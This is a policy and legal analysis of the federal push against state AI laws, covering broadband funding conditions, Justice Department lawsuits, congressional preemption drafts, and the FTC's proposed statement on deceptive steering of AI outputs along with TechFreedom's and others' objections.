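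The states have a harder case on broadband funding because of two provisions in the BEAD statute. One exempts the department's decisions from the general law against arbitrary agency action, which removes one of the three grounds that worked in Rhode Island. The other requires courts to uphold BEAD decisions unless they result from corruption, fraud or misconduct. The states could argue that the second provision protects only decisions the statute allows, and that the statute does not allow this one. Bullock says courts rarely accept such arguments.

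The remaining limits on funding conditions are constitutional. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of a state's highway money if the state allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. The Court said that Congress must state its conditions clearly, that they should relate to the purpose of the money, and that the pressure must not become compulsion. It found the drinking-age condition related to highway money because young drivers who drink make highways more dangerous.

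An AI law has no comparable link to broadband. A condition aimed at a state rule that made it harder to run a network with AI might be related closely enough to broadband, but a condition that covers Colorado's hiring rules or California's safety protocols is about AI policy in general. The states can also argue that they had no clear notice, because the government allocated the money in June 2023 and Trump announced the condition two and a half years later.

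Coercion seems a weaker argument against the condition than its lack of any connection to broadband, though Bullock thinks the condition is arguably coercive. The Court found coercion in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), when Congress threatened to take all of a state's Medicaid funding unless the state expanded the program. Medicaid money made up more than 10% of a typical state's budget every year. In *Dole* the amount was under half of 1%. If the non-deployment funds come to $21 billion, an equal split among the 56 states and territories would be $375 million each. All the states together spend about $3 trillion a year, so the $21 billion is around 0.7% of one year's spending, and a state could lose its share only once. Rural states with small budgets would lose proportionally more, but most states would be far closer to *Dole* than to *NFIB*.

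A state could win on that point and still be worse off for having passed its law, because the case might take years and the state's residents would not benefit from the money in the meantime.

Szóka seems not to have addressed the broadband condition. The states' argument about grants would be similar to the argument about agency authority in the FCC filing he co-signed. But withholding money is a different power from preemption, so a person could consistently reject FCC preemption and think that the federal government has wide discretion over its grants.

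### The argument for acting before Congress does

Defenders of the order often share Szóka's goal of a federal framework passed by Congress. On the day of the signing, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) praised Trump for taking on a patchwork of state AI laws that it thinks will deprive small businesses of useful tools, and called on Congress to make the policy permanent through a federal framework. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two free-market technology analysts, see the order as lawful pressure on the states while Congress stalls.

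The Justice Department has a decent argument for suing states over their AI laws. Companies have to comply with state laws from the day they take effect, and Congress had already failed twice to act. If a state law is unconstitutional, the department can challenge it in court without waiting for a new federal statute. A judge decides, and the state keeps its law if the department is wrong. Szóka's objection to FCC preemption doesn't apply to these lawsuits, because an agency that sues is asking a court to apply the Constitution, not making its own rules.

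The administration also said it had few targets. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Sacks said the lawsuits were meant for the most burdensome laws. He called Colorado's "probably the most excessive" and was unsure whether the government would go after California or New York. The government did start with Colorado, which was reasonable given what the state's own governor thought of the law.

The defense works much better for lawsuits than for grants. A state facing a weak lawsuit pays some legal fees and wins, but it may give in to a legally weak funding condition before a court hears the case. The pressure is also hardest to resist for states that depend on federal money, regardless of how bad their AI laws are.

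Winning in court would not produce a national standard either. If the department defeated every state law it sued over, companies would face fewer rules, but no federal rule would replace them, and legislatures could try again with different wording. Goodwin (2025), a law firm, doubted from the start that the administration could achieve by executive order what it had failed to get from Congress, and noted that a wave of new state rules would take effect the next month.

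### What the states did next

The order has not generally deterred states from regulating AI. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that they were increasingly doing so despite Trump's warning. By then legislators had introduced more AI bills than in 2025, according to a count by the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum cited in The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026). Illinois had sent its governor a bill requiring developers of advanced AI to adopt guidelines against catastrophes such as biological attacks. California was considering a ban on firing or disciplining workers based solely on an AI's judgment.

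Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon had all passed laws on how chatbots deal with their users, especially minors. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are Republican states with large rural areas, and Bullock expected such states to be most sensitive to the threat of losing broadband money. They still passed laws, but on child safety, where Sacks had promised to leave states alone. The order may have steered them toward that subject and away from riskier ones, although chatbots for children were also a popular subject everywhere. A count of bills also can't show how many legislators decided not to write one.

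The order has not so far stopped the patchwork of state AI laws from growing, if that was its purpose. This is awkward for its defenders and supports the view that only a federal statute could stop it. But the growth also makes a statute harder to pass, because every new state law has sponsors and beneficiaries who will want to keep it.

### Congress after the midterms

The White House has since asked Congress, in a published policy framework, to preempt state laws inconsistent with its approach. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described the draft as one of a growing number of frameworks and reported a safety group's complaint that it does too little about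 the dangers of advanced AI.

A three-year limit makes preemption easier to accept, since states would get their powers back if Congress did nothing more. It also gives companies less of what they want, because a company that spends a year building its products around the federal rules would have two years before fifty legislatures could pass their own rules again. Szóka's September 2025 proposal had no expiry date, and it dealt with consumer protection rather than the dangers of advanced AI that worried the safety group.

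The Democrats' victory in the November midterms changes whose agreement a federal AI law needs. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects many new members to want heavy regulation. Trump can veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. Londono hopes this will push the two sides toward a light federal law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, also thinks a federal standard is possible, but does not expect the election to end the patchwork of state laws.

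Although the president can veto a bill, he can't pass one without Congress, and deadlock would leave state laws in place. Supporters of preemption therefore have more reason than their opponents to compromise. Democrats might like one part of Szóka's plan, the continuing role for state attorneys general. They would probably object to its ban on private lawsuits and to letting the FTC take over a state's case while Trump is president.

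## The FTC's statement on AI accuracy and Szóka's objection

Szóka had asked the FTC for a policy statement on AI before Trump ordered one. In the October 2025 filing against FCC preemption, Szóka and colleagues also complained that companies could not tell how the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices applied to AI. The FTC had brought several AI cases, but the companies had settled all of them, so no judge had tested the agency's theories. Szóka and colleagues wanted the FTC to hold public workshops, then release a draft statement for comment, with concrete examples from past cases. One such case was against DoNotPay, a company that advertised a "robot lawyer" that could not do a lawyer's work. Szóka and colleagues did not ask the FTC to address state laws, which they thought "Congress alone" could preempt.

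Trump's order therefore called for the kind of document TechFreedom wanted, but for a purpose that TechFreedom thought it could not serve. Jung argued in February 2026 that courts were unlikely to find that state AI laws conflict with Section 5 of the FTC Act, because Congress wrote it in general terms that don't specify what an AI company must do. He concluded that the FTC would have to issue a formal rule. That could take years and would require two rounds of public notice and comment, evidence that the deceptive practice is widespread, and probably hearings on disputed facts.

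Jung also doubted that there was anything to preempt. He wrote that no state law then in effect forced companies to build political bias into their models, and that the best-known case of "woke AI", Gemini depicting the founding fathers as Black, was Google's own doing. He expected Colorado to argue that its law makes models more accurate, because a model trained on past hiring decisions can repeat the prejudice in them.

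On 10 March, the day before the order's deadline, TechFreedom sent the FTC an open letter. Szóka and Jung signed it, although TechFreedom's release about it quotes only Jung. In TechFreedom's *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026), they wrote that Section 5 "by its terms, preempts no state law", but accepted that a particular state law might conflict with it. They also accused Trump of expecting states to give in to a non-binding document, which is probably the most direct criticism of the order that Szóka has signed.

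Most of the letter is about procedure. The FTC's 1983 statement on deception summarized decided cases, but none of the 13 AI consumer protection cases on the agency's website seemed to have produced a ruling on the merits. Both remaining commissioners were Republicans, so nobody inside the agency was likely to dissent. Szóka and Jung reminded Chairman Andrew Ferguson that in 2024 he had objected to agencies making "de facto rules" through non-binding statements. They asked the FTC to seek public comments, partly because courts give more weight to an agency's view when the public has had a chance to criticize it. The FTC missed its deadline and then asked for comments, though the letter may not have been the reason.

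### The FTC's proposal of 1 July

The commissioners voted 2-0 to publish a draft on 1 July 2026 and gave the public until the end of the month to respond. In its press release, the FTC (2026) said that companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' outputs to pursue undisclosed ideological goals.

The law firm Arnold & Porter's analysis, *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), sets out the FTC's reasoning. AI companies have told customers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to do what the user asks as well as the technology allows, and customers believe them. A company that secretly trains its system to pursue some other goal is therefore misleading its customers. The FTC's example is a developer that distorts answers to factual questions to correct what it sees as "historical injustices".

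Under the FTC's statement, a company does not violate Section 5 when its model makes something up because of the limits of the technology, though it may if it misstated how often that happens. A company can also avoid liability by disclosing what it has trained the model to do. The disclosure must be prominent and persistent enough to change what customers expect, so a sentence in the terms of service would not be enough.

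The agency then applied this theory to Colorado's revised AI law, under which a developer may be liable when a customer uses its product in a way that discriminates. The FTC predicts that developers will quietly alter outputs to reduce that risk. It would not accept compliance with state law as a defense. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the agency's conclusion that a state law which "requires an AI firm to deceive its consumers obviously conflicts with" the purpose of Section 5.

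That is hard to dispute, but the FTC has not shown that Colorado's law requires anyone to deceive. It predicts that developers will choose to hide what they do. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, an article in Tech Policy Press, found that the agency had offered a fairly aggressive theory for regulating AI models and no meaningful argument for preemption. This is an odd result for an order meant to reduce AI regulation. Arnold & Porter warned that even businesses that only fine-tune or deploy someone else's model could face enforcement.

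### Szóka's First Amendment objection

Szóka, Jung and Santana Boulton, a legal fellow at TechFreedom, filed their comments on 31 July. They commended the FTC for consulting the public, then argued that the First Amendment rules out the whole approach.

They first distinguish commercial from non-commercial speech. Commercial speech, mainly advertising, does "no more than propose a commercial transaction", and the First Amendment protects it less. The FTC has long policed it. But they argue that when a chatbot answers a question about history, its developer is engaging in non-commercial speech, which has full protection. They make an exception for a chatbot that recommends a product because of a hidden financial interest.

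They also object to the FTC's view that a company's motives are irrelevant. They argue that speech is commercial only if the speaker has an economic motive, so the agency must prove one. They cite *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), but the passage they quote shows only that an economic motive is not enough by itself to make speech commercial.

Szóka and colleagues argue that even if the FTC sues only over a company's advertising, it can't tell whether a promise of objectivity is false without judging how objective the AI's answers are. In 2004 the activist group MoveOn asked the FTC to act against Fox News over its slogan, "Fair and Balanced". The chairman, Timothy Muris, declined because he would have had to evaluate the news itself. Encyclopedia publishers made even bolder promises, such as the *Encyclopedia Americana*'s 1922 offer of "scholarly impartiality" without political or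 religious prejudice. The FTC has sued encyclopedia publishers over their sales practices, but according to Szóka and colleagues it has never policed the objectivity of what they print.

The agency has sometimes challenged advertisements for books. *Rodale Press* (1967) concerned a health encyclopedia whose advertising, the FTC found, told readers they could prevent most diseases. *FTC v. Agora Financial* (2020) concerned a publisher's book about type 2 diabetes. The judge declined to decide whether the book's medical advice was sound and found only two advertising claims that the FTC could act on. One was that the method did not involve changing your diet, though part of it was entirely about diet. The other was that science had proven the method could reverse diabetes in 28 days, though there was no evidence that anyone had tested this. Szóka and colleagues distinguish both cases from the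 FTC's proposal because the cases involved health and claims that were easy to disprove.

Szóka and colleagues rely mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Texas had tried to limit how social media companies moderate posts because it thought their feeds were skewed against conservatives. The Supreme Court rejected that aim, writing that it is not the government's job to decide what mix of private speech is balanced. Szóka and colleagues think the FTC would be doing to chatbots what Texas tried to do to feeds. The comparison is good but not exact, since Texas did not accuse the companies of breaking a promise to their customers.

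The filing also contains a narrower argument that doesn't depend on the Constitution. Szóka and colleagues argue that the AI slogans the FTC quotes, including xAI's description of its chatbot Grok as "truth-seeking", are puffery, meaning vague boasts that nobody can prove false. The FTC generally ignores puffery, and in 2020 a federal appeals court dismissed on similar grounds a claim that YouTube had misled people by praising free speech while restricting videos from PragerU, a conservative media group.

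Their most convincing objection is to the FTC's evidence. The FTC cited a *Forbes* article about an Anthropic report to show what consumers expect. The report found that 8.7% of users check the facts and claims that matter to them, which the agency recast as a finding that people accept AI outputs unchecked more than 90% of the time. But people may skip checking because they are busy, and not checking an answer doesn't show that they believe the system is neutral.

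Szóka and colleagues argue that a company can't always solve the problem with a disclaimer either. The government may make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their products, but political bias in AI is very controversial. They say the FTC would be forcing companies to disparage their own products by telling users they are "not designed to give the best answer possible", even though developers make these choices because they think the answers are better. This objection is strong against a label like "biased" but weaker against a plain statement such as "we adjust these scores to reduce differences between racial groups".

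Szóka and colleagues would rather let the market address bias, since users can ask several chatbots the same question and compare the answers. This works better for obvious bias than for hidden bias.

The filing quotes the FTC's worry about Colorado but never discusses whether federal law preempts the state's. Its First Amendment argument still affects that question. If the First Amendment prevents the FTC from treating slanted answers as deception, then Section 5 creates no duty for a state law to conflict with. This doesn't help Colorado much, because the same reasoning could be used against a state that tried to dictate what a model says.

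### A promise of accurate answers under the 1983 test

Under its 1983 statement, the FTC must show that a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it is material, meaning likely to affect their choices.

Suppose an AI service costs $20 a month and advertises "accurate answers", but its developers have secretly trained it to play down studies that find rent control reduces the housing supply. A subscriber asks whether rent control has that effect, and the service replies that there is little evidence for it.

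On the FTC's reading, the company has promised to aim for accuracy while hiding another aim. A reasonable subscriber believes the promise, as most users do. The promise is material because accuracy is the main thing she is paying for, and the developers' good intentions make no difference. The company could have avoided the problem with a prominent notice.

On Szóka's reading, the case fails at the start because "accurate answers" is too vague to disprove, and the FTC would have to take a side in an argument among economists to show that this answer was inaccurate. The agency also has no survey showing that subscribers expect neutrality on housing policy. The company is weakest on materiality, because the FTC presumes that claims a business chooses to make in its advertising matter to customers. Szóka and colleagues would not apply that presumption to promises made under government pressure,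 such as the pledge of neutrality that a proposed federal contracting rule would require, but this company advertised voluntarily.

Szóka's objection probably succeeds on these facts. But if the advertisement had said "we never adjust answers for political reasons", and the FTC had obtained a memo with instructions for staff to do so in answers about rent control, the agency could have compared the promise with the memo without deciding how rent control affects housing. The judge in *Agora* made a similar comparison between the advertisement and the book.

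This is the FTC's best argument, and Szóka's earlier work gives it some support. The October filing describes the FTC's action against IntelliVision, which allegedly falsely claimed that its facial recognition software was free of gender and racial bias, and lists it among clear examples of deception. Many AI products are closer to face matching than to commentary on public affairs. For example, a tool that scores tenants or job applicants makes predictions that people can test.

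Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to say it is targeting misleading commercial statements, not editorial judgment. On preemption, the firm thinks the agency might argue that laws like Colorado's obstruct the purpose of Section 5 by pushing developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully. That argument is stronger than claiming that Colorado's law requires deception, but it would still have to overcome the presumption against preemption.

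### Sayyed: a sound aim and a bad method

Bilal Sayyed, TechFreedom's senior competition counsel, ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021. He filed separately and in a personal capacity, so his views are not necessarily Szóka's. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) agreed with the FTC that consumers deserve to know when a company has designed a system to pursue goals materially different from those they would expect. He also agreed that a company's motive for deceiving people is irrelevant. Szóka instead asked whether the speech is commercial in the first place.

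Sayyed objected to how the FTC reached its conclusion. The agency combined different companies' slogans into one promise for the whole industry, when it should have examined each company's claims and surveyed consumers if the meaning was unclear. It admits that AI systems normally pursue several goals at once and that users often expect this, but it never explains which hidden goals are unlawful. Its examples of bad goals all lean left, and it exempts some safety refusals and cybersecurity limits even though an undisclosed safety rule also steers users away from what they asked for. The FTC relied on a single news story about one Anthropic employee's remarks to suggest that companies secretly distort facts.

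He would limit the theory to things that can be checked, such as whether a system consulted the sources it was supposed to or followed a stated constraint. That would probably cover the promise about political adjustments, but not the promise of accurate answers on a contested question.

Sayyed also argued that state and federal law do not conflict, a point about preemption that Szóka's filing lacks. The FTC itself says that adequate disclosure prevents deception, so by Sayyed's reasoning a developer in Colorado can alter its outputs as far as state law requires, tell its users, and comply with both laws.

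Sayyed argues that a company can rely on a disclosure even if the government has no right to demand it, because the company may describe its product voluntarily and in its own words. In his view, the constitutional problem in Szóka's point about compelled speech arises only when the FTC dictates the description. This seems right. Sayyed advised the agency to delete its preemption analysis and say only that obeying state law does not excuse deception.

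### The other comments

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) favors uniform federal AI policy, as Szóka does, and thinks the First Amendment protects chatbot answers. But ICLE knew of no state AI law that makes it impossible to obey the FTC Act. As an example of a real conflict, it cited *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), in which state law required generic drug makers to strengthen their warning labels and federal law stopped them from doing so on their own. The FTC had instead relied on a case about natural gas, a field Congress had taken over completely.

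ICLE added that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others already warn users that answers may be wrong. This only partly answers the FTC, because a warning about mistakes doesn't disclose deliberate steering.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, defended the state laws in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026). It argued that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, including laws against discrimination, so compliance can't mislead them. That goes a little too far, since a customer can expect a company to obey the law without knowing that it has altered a score. EPIC argued more convincingly that discrimination by an algorithm may itself be an unfair practice under Section 5, as the FTC suggested when it acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition that produced false matches. A company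 that ignored a state anti-discrimination law to please the FTC might then break federal law as well.

EPIC agrees with Szóka that only Congress can preempt state AI laws, but doesn't want Congress to preempt all of them. It asked the FTC to rescind the statement entirely, whereas ICLE and Sayyed suggested revisions. Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, filed joint comments (*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier*, 2026). Public Knowledge had already rejected the FCC's claim to preempt state AI laws.

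The FTC does not appear to have finalized the statement. The Federal Register still listed it as a proposal at the end of August 2026, more than five months after the order's deadline.
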